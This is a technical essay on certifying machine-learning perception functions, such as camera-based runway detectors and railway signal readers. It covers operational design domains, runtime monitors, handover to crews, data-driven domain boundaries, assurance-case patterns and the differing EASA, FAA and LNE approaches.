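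FFI describes three handover hazards, all of which could occur in this landing. *Mode confusion* occurs when the person's belief about who is in control doesn't match the system's state, as when the pilot thinks the camera is still guiding the aircraft after its guidance has been withdrawn. An *unfair transition* gives control to someone who isn't ready, such as a pilot who suddenly has to fly close to the ground in fog. *Stuck in transition* means that the handover takes so long that nobody controls the vehicle properly. An image monitor that keeps raising and cancelling its alarm could cause this, so once the system has withdrawn the camera's guidance, that guidance should stay off for the rest of the approach.

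The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. One of Confiance.ai's design principles for monitors, as listed by Kaakai and Raffi, is that they must not share a dangerous failure with the function they monitor, and the same should apply to the fallback. A pilot looking out of the window is a poor backup for a camera when fog hides the runway from both. A radio-based instrument landing system is a better choice, if the airport and aircraft have one and the crew is qualified to use it in that visibility.

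In FFI's truck example, if the driver doesn't take over when the domain is about to end, the truck slows to a stop in its lane as a last resort. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that vehicles need a hierarchy of such *minimal risk conditions*, because different failures leave them with different abilities. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can abandon the landing and climb away. In the fog landing, the system could switch to instrument guidance if available and otherwise tell the crew to climb. The crew can do this without seeing the runway if the aircraft still has reliable attitude, speed and navigation data from sources other than the camera.

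## Whether the domain of a perception model can be fully specified

A monitor can detect when an aircraft leaves the landing cone because engineers have defined the cone's limits. Nobody has defined comparable limits for most of the other things that affect an image, such as haze, glare or worn paint, and it is doubtful whether anyone could.

### A list with no natural end

Cappi and colleagues note that the list of conditions for a vision-based landing system could be infinite, depending on the level of detail. The list includes temperature, wind, visibility, sensor noise, the runway's slope and roughness, and fixed obstacles. They also cite ISO 34503, the international standard for describing the operating domains of automated road vehicles. They interpret it to mean that the real conditions a system may meet, its *target operational domain*, cannot be specified.

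The published standard is milder. It states that no practical definition of a domain will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, but the same clause calls the target domain a "description/specification" of an environment (ISO, 2023). The stronger reading fits the draft that ISO (2022) circulated for comment, in which "target domain" meant the real-world conditions themselves. Both texts acknowledge that a gap will remain, and call for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

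A finite list can still define a domain, but it needs a rule for the properties it omits. If the rule excludes any landing with an unlisted property, no landing qualifies, because every landing has some property that nobody listed, such as the phase of the moon. The rule therefore has to let unlisted properties vary. The maker then claims that the detector works whatever their values, and this claim gets broader as the list gets shorter.

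Under a similar rule in ISO 34503, a developer who names a broad attribute accepts everything the standard's taxonomy places beneath it. In the 2022 draft's example, if a vehicle can handle only light rain (below 2.5 mm an hour), its domain has to specify light rain, because "rainfall" alone would include a downpour. By the same reasoning, a runway domain that allows "clear daylight" includes low sun, a runway still wet from a shower and the long shadow of a hangar.

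The usual reply is to restrict the domain to a subset of the situations a person could handle, as the runway team did in several steps. Each restriction excludes more landings, so four independent restrictions that each kept 70 per cent would together keep only 24 per cent.

Restricting the domain works best for places, because people can list them. An applicant could limit the detector to 200 named runways and test it on every one, and a railway operator knows where each signal on a line is. Light, dirt and wear can't be fully listed in this way, because they vary continuously and in combination. Restricting the domain to named runways therefore reduces the number of unlisted properties but can't eliminate them.

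### Parameters chosen by people

A person chooses which properties to list when specifying the domain, but a neural network may be sensitive to others. Picard and colleagues concede this with their example of temperature, which a train driver would ignore. They also warn that small biases in the data can have almost unpredictable effects on a system's behaviour.

Ryan and McDermid, two safety researchers at the University of York, took this further in 2024. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, they argue that a network's domain consists of arrays of numbers, and therefore differs fundamentally from a human description of roads, weather and traffic. They accept that such descriptions work for conventional products. Engineers can build a component for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands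 the environment in much the same way as the designers, and can act when something is wrong. An autonomous system that relies on machine learning has neither advantage. Ryan and McDermid conclude that tests based too heavily on the human description will give false confidence, and that adding more conditions and data will at best "plug a few more holes", perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

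Their position paper has only two examples. One is a piece of street art that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. The other is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. A person could have described either situation in ordinary words and listed it, so these failures are at least as much evidence of incomplete lists as of a difference in kind. The detector that apparently relied on X-Plane's runway textures is better evidence for the York argument, because no expert would have listed that property.

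#### How far image-level properties help

Restating the domain in terms of brightness, contrast and blur partly answers the objection, because these properties are closer to what the model receives. A drop in contrast shows up in the image-level domain even if nobody listed its cause.

But an image can vary in far more ways than a handful of properties can describe. Suppose a specification sets ten properties of a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each to one part in 1,000. That sorts the possible images into at most $10^{30}$ groups. There are about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ possible images, so an average group still contains about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$. Nearly all are meaningless noise, but the others can differ in texture, markings and surroundings. The frosted-glass blur that the image check missed is a small-scale example.

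Engineers can add properties, but only of certain kinds. Cappi and colleagues require every parameter to have a recognised name and be understandable by a human. The ISO draft also requires the vehicle to have access to each attribute's value in near real time, so that it can compare current conditions with the domain. Both rules are sensible, since engineers must understand a parameter to review it and a system must measure it to act on it. Together they rule out many of the features that worry Ryan and McDermid.

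#### Asking the model instead

Ryan and McDermid propose instead that developers design and train the model from the human description, then examine the trained model to find where it actually works. The developers would describe the gaps in real-world terms for the safety analysis, and retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. They would design monitors to look for these gaps, rather than assume that fog is hard for the model because it is hard for people.

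Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is and regard the translation into real-world terms as a substantial challenge. Any interrogation also needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and those depend on a human definition of a runway. Interrogation can test the written domain but can't replace it, because the maker has to decide where the product is supposed to work, and studying the network can't reveal that.

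Random sampling is a stronger reply to the York argument. If the test images come from a random sample of real landings, unlisted properties vary in the sample as they do in service, so the measured failure rate includes their effects. The earlier calculations of sample size then hold whatever features the network has learned to use. The measured rate is an average, and it applies only while operations resemble those in the sample. This reasoning doesn't extend to generated images, in which only the properties built into the generator vary. An applicant can therefore defend an average failure rate without a complete list of parameters, but can't promise that the model works at every point in the domain.

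### Conditions that a monitor can't check

A novelty, such as the take-off in unusually warm air, lies inside the domain only because the specification lacks a parameter. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* contains a short argument that monitoring may be unable to detect such points. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A novelty has permitted values for every parameter in the specification.
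2. A monitor that checks those parameters will accept it.
3. To reject it, the monitor would need information about the missing parameter.
4. If engineers could detect that parameter in operation, they would already have put it in the specification, and the point would not be a novelty.

Kaakai and colleagues add that the point would then be nominal. But by their own definition, it would be an outlier unless the engineers also extended the domain to include the new conditions and collected data for them.

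The last step is the weak one, because it equates being able to measure a condition with knowing that it matters. In the take-off example, this distinction has no effect as long as the monitor receives only altitude and Mach number. But a monitor that flagged unusual readings from any of the aircraft's sensors would flag record heat, even if nobody had connected temperature with the model's answers.

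Camera images also carry traces of many conditions that nobody listed. For instance, a general measurement of edges can reveal a blurred lens even if no parameter describes what is on the lens. The amount of information in an image makes its domain hard to bound, but it also gives a monitor more chances to detect an anomaly. Still, a condition may leave no trace, or only one that the monitor doesn't measure, and an alarm doesn't show whether the condition affects the model's answer. The argument therefore proves that a check on the specified parameters can't find novelties, but not that every other kind of monitor must miss them. The paper's wording, "may not be detectable", is suitably cautious.

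The same reasoning makes it hard to meet the paper's own requirement that training data contain no novelties, because developers can't remove points they have no way of recognising. They can only document how they searched for missing parameters.

Kaakai and colleagues offer three partial remedies:

- *Better identification of parameters.* They put particular weight on a rigorous and comprehensive search during development. This prevents some novelties, but it depends on the same human judgement that missed the parameter in the first place.
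- *Limits on outputs.* These catch only answers outside the permitted range, which is wide for a runway system. At 3 nautical miles, the cone extends about 390 m on either side of the centreline, so a sideways error of 300 m could pass.
- *Feedback from service.* Engineers analyse operational data for signs that the domain is wrong, and then revise it.

Feedback takes time, especially for a small fleet. If a condition occurs in 1 landing in 10,000, a fleet needs about 30,000 landings to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. A hundred aircraft making four landings a day each would need 75 days, and five aircraft at the same rate would need about four years. Passengers are also exposed to the condition before anyone knows about it. Engineers may never notice a wrong answer that stays within limits, unless another sensor contradicts it.

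### A domain that changes after approval

Kaakai and colleagues expect that discoveries in testing or service will usually lead to a redefined domain, with an additional parameter or a different range. The world can also change after the domain is written. Suppose that, years after a model passed its tests, a railway replaces the filament lamps in its signals with LEDs that flicker too fast for a driver to see. A camera with a short exposure may then record a lit lamp as dark in some frames. If the written domain lists only the type of signal, the time of day and the weather, it still covers these images, even though they are new to the model.

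Any revision affects the evidence behind the approval, but some revisions affect much more of it than others.

| Revision | Existing test results | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow a range | Those from the remaining region still hold, but the average failure rate may change | Give the excluded region to the crew or another function |
| Widen a range, same model | Those from the old region still hold | Collect data and test in the new region |
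| Add a parameter, same model | They hold only for the values that occurred in the tests | Find those values for old records and fill the gaps |
| Retrain the model | They describe a model no longer in use | Repeat the tests across the whole domain |

Retraining is the most disruptive change. Ryan and McDermid warn that it may shift the region in which the model actually works, and that a substantial shift requires updating the safety analysis and possibly the system's design. For example, a new version might find runways with worn paint but miss snowy ones that the old version found. Testing every new version on the same images also weakens the evidence, because developers gradually select versions that happen to do well on those images.

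EU aviation rules already divide changes to an approved design into minor and major ones, and major changes generally need EASA's approval. A narrower range could be an ordinary operating limitation. Retraining is harder to treat as a minor change because it can alter the model's output for any input, even when it is meant to fix only one fault.

The certificate can therefore cover only a particular version of the domain and the model, and it needs a procedure for finding out when that version has become wrong. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to decide in advance which data to record for a continuous safety assessment. They must also set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that their design assumptions still hold. Christensen and colleagues list counterparts of both objectives in the draft that EASA released for comment in 2026. For the signal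 reader, a suitable metric might be how often a lamp seems to go out and come back within a few frames. A sudden rise would point to the LEDs, even though no parameter in the domain describes them.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

The method of Christensen and colleagues for deriving a domain from data is built on *kernels*, the bell-shaped functions it places on each recorded point $x_i$. For $n$ parameters, the height of a kernel at a new point $x$ is

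$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(x_k-x_{ik})^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma_{ik}$ determines how far the point's influence extends along parameter $k$. An expert doesn't have to choose it, because it follows from the gaps in the data. Let $\tilde d$ be the median distance between a point and its nearest neighbour, and let $d_{ik}$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its own nearest neighbour along parameter $k$. With $N$ points, and apart from a small lower limit,

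$$\sigma_{ik}^2=\tilde d^{\,2}\,\ln N\; e^{-d_{ik}/\tilde d}$$

Points in crowded regions get wide kernels that bridge the gaps between them, while isolated points get narrow ones and have little influence. As more distinct conditions are added, the gaps shrink and the boundary fits the data more closely. The program merges repeated records first, because duplicates would make the median gap misleadingly small.

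#### The collision-avoidance tests

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified collision-avoidance functions whose correct domains they knew. The vertical function advises on climbing and descending, and the horizontal function advises on turning. They checked each derived domain with a million test points, of which 79 per cent lay inside the correct domain for the vertical function and 74 per cent for the horizontal one.

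| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used | 4 | 7 |
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of accepted points that were valid | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Share of valid points accepted | 59% | 46% |

The derived domains almost never included an invalid condition, but they left out roughly half of the valid ones, even though the threshold was designed to exclude no more than 10 per cent of them. That limit applies only to conditions like those in the recordings, and many of the test points came from parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped much. At the lowest threshold, 5,000 of the vertical states gave virtually the same result as all 622,110.

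These tests provide little evidence about the method's main advantage, its ability to follow irregular shapes. Both correct domains were boxes, with an independent range for each parameter, so a table could have described them perfectly. A more demanding test removed from the vertical domain the region where the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other's altitude and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from the removed region. The kernel method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once it had examples of points to exclude.

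The choice of threshold matters more as the number of parameters grows. In an artificial five-parameter domain with 1,000 recorded points, a fixed threshold of 0.5 let in 86 per cent of the points outside it. In a separate test on three artificial domains, including this one, a threshold set from held-out data let in at most 6.4 per cent.

### From a few numbers to a million pixels

In the collision-avoidance tests, the domain's boundary is defined on the same numbers that the network receives. For a camera-based model, it would have to be defined on pixel values. Christensen and colleagues did not test images, but their analysis suggests how hard this would be. The typical gap between $N$ points in $n$ dimensions shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, so halving it takes $2^n$ times as many points.

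| Inputs | Dimensions | Increase in data needed to halve the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude and Mach number | 2 | 4 times |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | 16 times |
| Position and attitude in the landing cone | 6 | 64 times |
| Horizontal collision avoidance | 7 | 128 times |
| Largest artificial test | 12 | 4,096 times |
| Greyscale image, 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 1,000,000 | About $10^{301{,}030}$ times |

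The last row overstates the problem, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. For example, images of one runway in fixed light and weather vary only with the aircraft's position and attitude. The more basic difficulty is that the distance between two images' pixel values indicates little about what the images show.

Suppose a branch hides one of two red lamps and darkens 100 pixels by 200 levels each. The distance between the old and new images is $\sqrt{100\times200^2}=2{,}000$. If the camera instead brightens all million pixels by 10 levels, the distance is $\sqrt{10^6\times10^2}=10{,}000$. A harmless change in exposure moves the image five times as far as a change that turns one signal into another. If a kernel has the same width in every direction and is wide enough to accept the brighter image, it would also accept the one with the hidden lamp.

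The distance measure is already slightly wrong in the horizontal collision-avoidance test. Bearings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but the kernels calculate the difference as 358°. Engineers can correct this with a formula for angles, but they have no comparable formula for pixels.

A neural network could supply a more meaningful distance by converting each image into a shorter list of features. Christensen and colleagues excluded learned detectors from their comparison because these would need their own training, assurance and operating domain. An applicant who used such a detector to define the perception model's domain would then have to specify a domain for the detector too.

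Memory would also be a problem, since the method keeps every recorded point. About 600,000 points with five parameters take up 48 MB. In the same format, the original LARD training set of 14,433 images would need about 230 GB at a million pixels per image. The program would also have to compare each new frame with every stored image.

The method could still draw a boundary around the aircraft's position and attitude, perhaps with a few weather readings and image measurements. Unlike a table of ranges, this boundary could leave out combinations that pilots never fly, and a monitor could check during the approach that the current values fall inside it. But two landings with identical values can produce images with different paint, shadows or glare, and the runway detector may find the runway on one landing and miss it on the other. The applicant can therefore only estimate how often the detector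 fails under those conditions. For the collision-avoidance network, a single test shows whether it is right for a given set of input values, because it gives only one answer for each set.

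## Building and judging the assurance argument

An applicant with a written domain, a checked dataset, a trained model and a set of monitors still has to convince an authority that together they produce a safe function. For conventional software, standards such as ED-12C contain most of the reasoning, so the applicant mainly has to show that it followed them. The equivalent standard for machine learning is still a draft, so the applicant has to write out the reasoning itself. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a talk about a research chair in Toulouse, describes certification in general as the evaluation of an argument that has to convince.

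### Five claims and what would defeat them

The argument for a learned component rests on five claims. Each needs evidence, and the team should write down in advance what would count as a *defeater*, a finding that shows the claim is false or that its evidence doesn't support it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The domain is correct and complete. | A link from each parameter to the intended function, a risk analysis, expert review and a comparison with records of real operations | A situation that the product must handle but the domain excludes, or a group of failures that no listed parameter explains |
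| 2. The dataset meets its requirements. | Counts for each combination of conditions, comparisons with the specified distributions, and a random sample of labels checked by hand | An empty cell, a systematic labelling error, or a requirement so vague that no dataset could fail it |
| 3. The model performs well enough on that dataset. | Failure rates with confidence limits, overall and for each condition, measured on the version that will fly | A failure rate above the limit in one condition, or test images that also appeared in training |
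| 4. This performance carries over to operation. | Tests on independent real cases with the intended camera, and matched pairs of real and simulated images | A lower score on the real image of each pair, or reliance on a cue that exists only in the simulator |
| 5. The system handles departures from the domain. | Detection rates, false alarms per approach and timed handovers to the crew | A departure without an alarm, an alarm that comes too late, or a fallback that fails in the same conditions |

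The other four claims depend on the first, because "complete", "representative" and "departure" have no meaning until someone has drawn the domain.

A simple formula shows how the claims combine. Let $p$ be the rate of dangerous answers inside the domain, $q$ the share of landings that take place outside it, $d$ the share of those that the system detects and hands over safely, and $r$ the rate of dangerous answers in the rest. The overall rate is

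$$P=(1-q)\,p+q\,(1-d)\,r$$

Suppose tests support a rate $p$ of 1 in 1,000, 2 per cent of landings are outside the domain ($q$), the system handles 90 per cent of those ($d$), and the model is dangerously wrong in half of the rest ($r$). The overall rate is then about 2 in 1,000, twice what the tests measured. Claims 2 to 4 support $p$, claim 5 supports $d$, and $q$ must come from operational records. The team usually has little evidence about $r$, because it designed the dataset to stay inside the domain. A cautious applicant would therefore set $r$ to 1, which raises the overall rate to about 3 in 1,000.

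If the domain's description omits a condition, $q$ does not include it. Landings in that condition count as inside the domain and raise the true value of $p$ above the tested value.

### How far the published runway case gets

Several teams have worked on the runway detector for different purposes, and together their publications touch on all five claims. The table divides the broader claims into parts because the evidence differs from part to part.

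| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. The domain is correct. | Left open | The original cone included positions with no valid image and excluded some crosswind landings. Bougacha and colleagues corrected both faults, but there may be others. |
| 1b. The domain is complete. | Left open | Cappi and colleagues accept that the list of conditions could be infinite. |
| 2a. The labels are accurate. | Assumed | For synthetic images, accuracy depends on the stored runway coordinates. |
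| 2b. The images cover the cone. | Shown for position only | Plots of the aircraft's position span the cone. |
| 2c. The images cover surfaces and surroundings. | Left open | A map shows variety, but there is no target to compare it with. |
| 2d. The test set represents the domain. | Assumed | Cappi and colleagues start from this assumption. |
| 2e. Synthetic images are suitable. | Left open | Cappi and colleagues leave the verification to future work. |
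| 3. The model performs well enough. | Left open | Researchers have scored several detectors, but the required margin around the runway is still "x pixels". |
| 4. The performance carries over to real landings. | Left open | The 103 hand-labelled real images have no exact positions. |
| 5a. The system detects departures in position and attitude. | Assumed | Dario and colleagues rely on other sensors for these values. |
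| 5b. The system handles unsuitable images. | Left open | The monitors reject many correct frames and accept many wrong ones. |

Only one claim has the status "shown", and its evidence is a set of plots that people judged by eye. Cappi and colleagues set out to design a dataset rather than certify a detector, so this isn't a criticism of them. But an applicant couldn't submit the published work as it stands and would have to decide which gap to fill first.

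Recordings of real approaches, suggested earlier for testing the simulator, are probably the best choice. They would provide evidence for claims 2d, 2e and 4, and would show whether pilots stay within the cone, which bears on claim 1a. They would not settle claim 1b, however many were collected.

Valentin and colleagues propose an additional condition, arguing that a model is not even minimally assurable unless its developers can show that it separates content, such as the runway's edges, from the style of a particular image source. Showing this would support claim 4 in the chain above. The assessor has good reason to stop the assessment if the model fails this test, but a model that passes may still be inaccurate, as the earlier results on pixel errors show.

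### Assurance-case patterns from Toulouse and Confiance.ai

An *assurance case* is a document that sets out an assurance argument and its evidence, and a *pattern* is a reusable template for part of an assurance case. Confiance.ai, which ended in September 2024, adopted assurance cases for verification and validation, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI project deploying AI in the service of critical systems*.

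The programme's engineers draw their arguments in *Goal Structuring Notation*, a standard type of diagram. The top box contains the main goal, such as "the detector finds the runway throughout the domain". Other boxes record context, such as the definition of the domain, and the strategy for dividing the goal into smaller ones. The engineers keep dividing goals until they can attach evidence to each one at the bottom. For instance, "the dataset is complete" might lead to "each of the 48 cells contains at least 50 test images", with the output of a counting program as evidence.

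In *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification*, Mussot, Jenn and colleagues (2024) connect these diagrams to a model of the engineering workflow. They identify the properties that make the system trustworthy and argue that it has them. Their tools then generate verification and validation plans for specific properties.

IRT SystemX commissioned an extension to Capella, a systems engineering program, from the software company Obeo to support this approach. Obeo's web page *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* explains that engineers attach properties to the items that pass from one activity to the next. These properties act as a kind of contract between activities. In the runway case, the team that collects images would have to deliver a dataset with the agreed coverage, and the team that trains the model could rely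 on it. If a later check found an empty cell, the engineers could see which parts of the argument depended on that coverage.

Obeo describes dividing claims until they are easy to prove or "are consensually deemed true". Relying on consensus is risky for claim 1. A program can count images, but the statement "no relevant parameter is missing" will usually rest on agreement among experts, and those who check the list may have the same blind spot as those who wrote it. The diagram at least lets an assessor see that the box contains a judgement and ask who made it.

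Railway engineers have tried to give this claim better support. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiß, Zeller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to define and maintain a domain and collect evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. The team, from Siemens and the German research organisation Fraunhofer, applied the approach to a fully automated railway system. They are right to ask only for sufficiency, given the objections to bounded domains, but the assessor then has to decide what is sufficient.

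#### Patterns for the draft standard

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Christophe Gabreau, Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus, Claire Pagetti of ONERA and colleagues present argument patterns for showing compliance with the objectives of the future aviation standard. They apply the patterns to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, using the outputs of the development process as evidence. They call the patterns a free interpretation of the draft standard and warn that some may have to change to fit the final text. Gabreau also worked on the 2021 white paper on certification.

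Collision avoidance is an easier case than runway detection because the lookup table supplies the right output at every grid point. An argument pattern that works for collision avoidance therefore doesn't show that anyone can complete the same argument for a camera-based system.

#### Putting a number on doubt

At the start of a project, the team has a template but no results. The template may offer several ways to support a claim, and some of the techniques may be immature. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) presents a method to help the team choose. Experts judge, in words or numbers, how uncertain they are about parts of the argument, and their answers are used to calculate the uncertainty in the claims those parts support. The paper demonstrates this on an argument about a model's robustness. The researchers planned to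 add the method to Capella.

Suppose the argument needs all five claims and the doubts about them are independent. An applicant who is 95 per cent sure of each claim can then be only about 77 per cent sure of the whole argument. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole, the applicant needs to be about 99 per cent sure of each claim. Test results can supply such a figure for claim 3, but for claim 1 it can only be a matter of opinion. An assessor should therefore use the final percentage as a guide to the weakest branch, not as the probability that the aircraft is safe.

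Overall trust scores also call for caution. According to Thales, Confiance.ai worked on combining measures of different attributes into an assessment of trustworthiness, which has no units and cannot be measured like a physical quantity. If the score were a simple average, four claims at 0.95 and one at 0.2 would give 0.8, even though the argument had failed.

The programme also produced a reference work on its engineering method. In *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues describe this work as a network of facts about development activities, their outputs and the reasons for key design decisions. A team can use it as a reminder of which activities should produce evidence, but it doesn't contain the evidence for any particular product.

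### Thales, Airbus and the two regulators

Thales holds that a system can be shown to be valid only for its intended use, which it equates with the operating domain. On this view, a claim that a detector "works" is incomplete without the conditions under which it works, and a certificate has to include them. The applicant promises nothing outside the domain, so most of the burden of proof falls on claims 1 and 5.

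Thales also expects checks during operation to increasingly compensate for the limits of design-stage assurance. The runway monitors, however, cannot make up for a weak argument about the model because they reject too many correct frames.

Thales has a useful rule for claim 1. A team may use AI to write requirements or to validate them, but should not use it for both, because the two steps could then share the same mistake. An applicant who let a language model draft the list of domain parameters would need people, or a different method, to check it.

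Military products raise a further problem because their operating conditions change quickly. In Thales's example, an enemy camouflages its tanks with vegetation overnight, and a detector starts to miss them. Every retrained version needs new evidence for claims 3 and 4, but Thales considers it infeasible to repeat the whole W-shaped lifecycle for each update. It calls for research with the authorities on how to weigh safety against mission needs. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart write for Airbus Defence and Space that current regulations and standards don't cover the shift from rules to data. They use the civil work of EASA and the joint committee to examine what military products need.

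In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi of Leonardo, Fabre of Airbus Helicopters and Cofer of Collins Aerospace argue for a common standard in civil aviation. They write that EASA began with general guidance, while its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prefers to learn from individual applications before writing broader rules. Companies fear having to prepare two sets of evidence for one product, which could make machine learning too expensive to use. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to endorse ED-324 once it is published. Until then, they suggest joint pilot projects and special conditions that both authorities accept.

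The two authorities have different reservations about the draft. EASA worries about whether the standard will be ready in time for its rulemaking, and wants the text to cover ground systems and reflect experience from several use cases. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

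- the precision of its outputs
- its behaviour inside and outside the domain
- its expected error in use
- the level of confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- the completeness of the data over the valid inputs

Most of the list belongs to claims 3 and 4 and takes the domain as given, so an applicant could satisfy all six items with a domain that left out freighters or warm air. The definition of behaviour is also odd. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, *intended behaviour* is the model's output for any input inside the domain, and *unintended behaviour* is its output for inputs outside. A detector that missed a runway in perfect conditions would be showing intended behaviour, and only the error measures would reveal the problem. The European approach has the opposite weakness, because a team can do every activity properly and still produce a poor model.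 An applicant who wants approval from both will need the whole chain.

### What an assessor can accept

The evidence an assessor needs depends on what happens when the function fails. Suppose the runway detector only draws a box on a display in clear daylight, and the pilot can see the runway through the window. Missing a runway would be a nuisance, and an assessor could reasonably accept expert judgement that the domain is complete and a few thousand independent test cases as evidence of performance. If the same detector guides the landing with no other source of guidance, a wrong box could kill everyone on board, so the assessor would need stronger evidence.

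For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are $10^{-5}$ per flight hour for a major failure, $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous one and $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one. To support these limits with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, an applicant would need about 300,000, 30 million and 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers avoid this problem with conventional software by relying on the rigour of its development instead of assigning it a failure probability. A learned component comes with a measured error rate, which the safety assessment has to account for.

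*A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* describes a dispute about how serious the gap is between machine learning's error rate and what critical functions require. Some people claim that machine learning levels off at about one error in 100 answers, which would rule it out for these functions. Others expect safety nets and development assurance to close the gap. The paper's target is one error in 100,000, which it proposes to reach by verifying whole regions of the input space as well as individual test points. It presents this as a new field of research rather than a finished method.

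These rates apply to single answers, so they need converting before they can be compared with limits per flight hour. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. At one error in 100,000 frames, the detector would make an error about every three hours of use. Most isolated errors do no harm if the system compares successive frames, but errors that persist through an approach can still do harm, and a rate per frame is a poor measure of them.

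Safety nets can help a great deal if they fail independently. If the detector and a second source of guidance each go wrong on 1 landing in 1,000, and the system hands over whenever they disagree, both will be wrong on only 1 landing in a million. But if 1 per cent of the detector's failures have a cause that also affects the other source, they will fail together on about 1 landing in 100,000. The assessor therefore has to look for shared causes, such as fog.

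EASA's concept paper and the draft standard currently set a limit of DAL C, which postpones the hardest cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that an applicant gets no reduction just because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system. The FAA prefers to start with functions at about DAL D that only advise the crew.

#### One function at two levels

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) worked through the case of ADIMA, a University of Stuttgart system that identifies the LEDs connected to an aircraft's electronics by how their voltage changes with current. ADIMA could serve cabin lighting at DAL D or emergency lighting at DAL A. Failing to detect any lights has no safety effect for cabin lighting but is hazardous for emergency lighting.

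The safety assessment also includes a catastrophic case, in which the system mistakes another device for an LED and starts a fire. It doesn't limit this hazard to emergency lighting. The cabin version can therefore stay at DAL D only if something outside the learned part prevents the fire.

Luettig and colleagues assessed ADIMA in two ways. They followed EASA's process and met key objectives, although many objectives did not apply because they concern how people use a system. They also tried the *Overarching Properties*, an FAA-supported framework for judging whether the defined behaviour is what people wanted, whether the implementation is correct under foreseeable conditions, and whether anything extra is harmless. This second assessment uncovered several defeaters in the machine-learning techniques. The case study shows that a team can comply with a process and still have unanswered objections,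 though a single case can't show that arguments are generally better than processes at finding faults.

#### Whether two assessors would agree

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on workshops about using assurance cases to certify autonomous machines. Participants struggled to find objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict, but several guidelines exist for structuring a case, and judging one takes expertise in both safety and data science.

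Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a supplier may prefer to give the aircraft manufacturer a finished module of the argument and hide its contents. For the runway detector, the manufacturer might then see the claim "the labels are accurate" without seeing the labels or the labelling rules. It could still ask for a random sample of the labels and have its own annotators check them.

There are no agreed criteria even for the narrower question of whether the data cover the domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process in the literature that meets EASA's combined requirement for completeness and representativeness. Most existing work deals only with completeness. Until there is an accepted process, the applicant and the authority should agree on numerical criteria before testing.

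### Certifying a product or a process

A product certificate covers a particular design for a declared use, while a process certificate covers how an organisation works. In France, the testing laboratory LNE offers process certification for AI. According to a slide by Delaborde (2023), the scheme is meant to guarantee that an AI product's makers have designed it correctly, not to certify the product itself.

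According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, the scheme is voluntary and open to any sector that uses machine learning. LNE set up a working group of developers, evaluators and users in 2020 to write the standard, and also invited public comments. Auditors examine four processes:

- *Design* turns a customer's needs into a specification.
- *Development* turns the specification into a version ready for evaluation, and includes training and the quality of the databases.
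- *Evaluation* checks that version against the specification before deployment.
- *Maintenance* keeps the function compliant while it is in use.

A certificate holder has follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months and a renewal audit after three years. LNE also certifies an organisation's broader management of AI under the international standard ISO 42001, and LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* recommends combining the two certifications.

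The scheme deliberately sets no requirements for individual AI functions, because those requirements depend on how each function is used. A certified company could therefore follow a sound procedure for defining an operating domain and still omit low-sun conditions from it. Its certificate would give an assessor some confidence in the records behind claims 1 and 2, such as who approved the labelling rules, but would not establish any model's failure rate.

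Customers can easily misread such a certificate. On LNE's page, a manager at the construction company Colas speaks of certifying "our Infracare solution", while two managers at the bank Crédit Agricole refer more accurately to their certified project method. LNE itself lists guaranteeing algorithm performance among the benefits for developers, but an audit of processes cannot guarantee this.

Aviation separates product from process less sharply. The authority approves a product, but much of the evidence for its software concerns how people developed it. This makes the FAA's objection to the draft standard important. If learning assurance shows only that a team worked carefully, claims 3 and 4 have no direct support.

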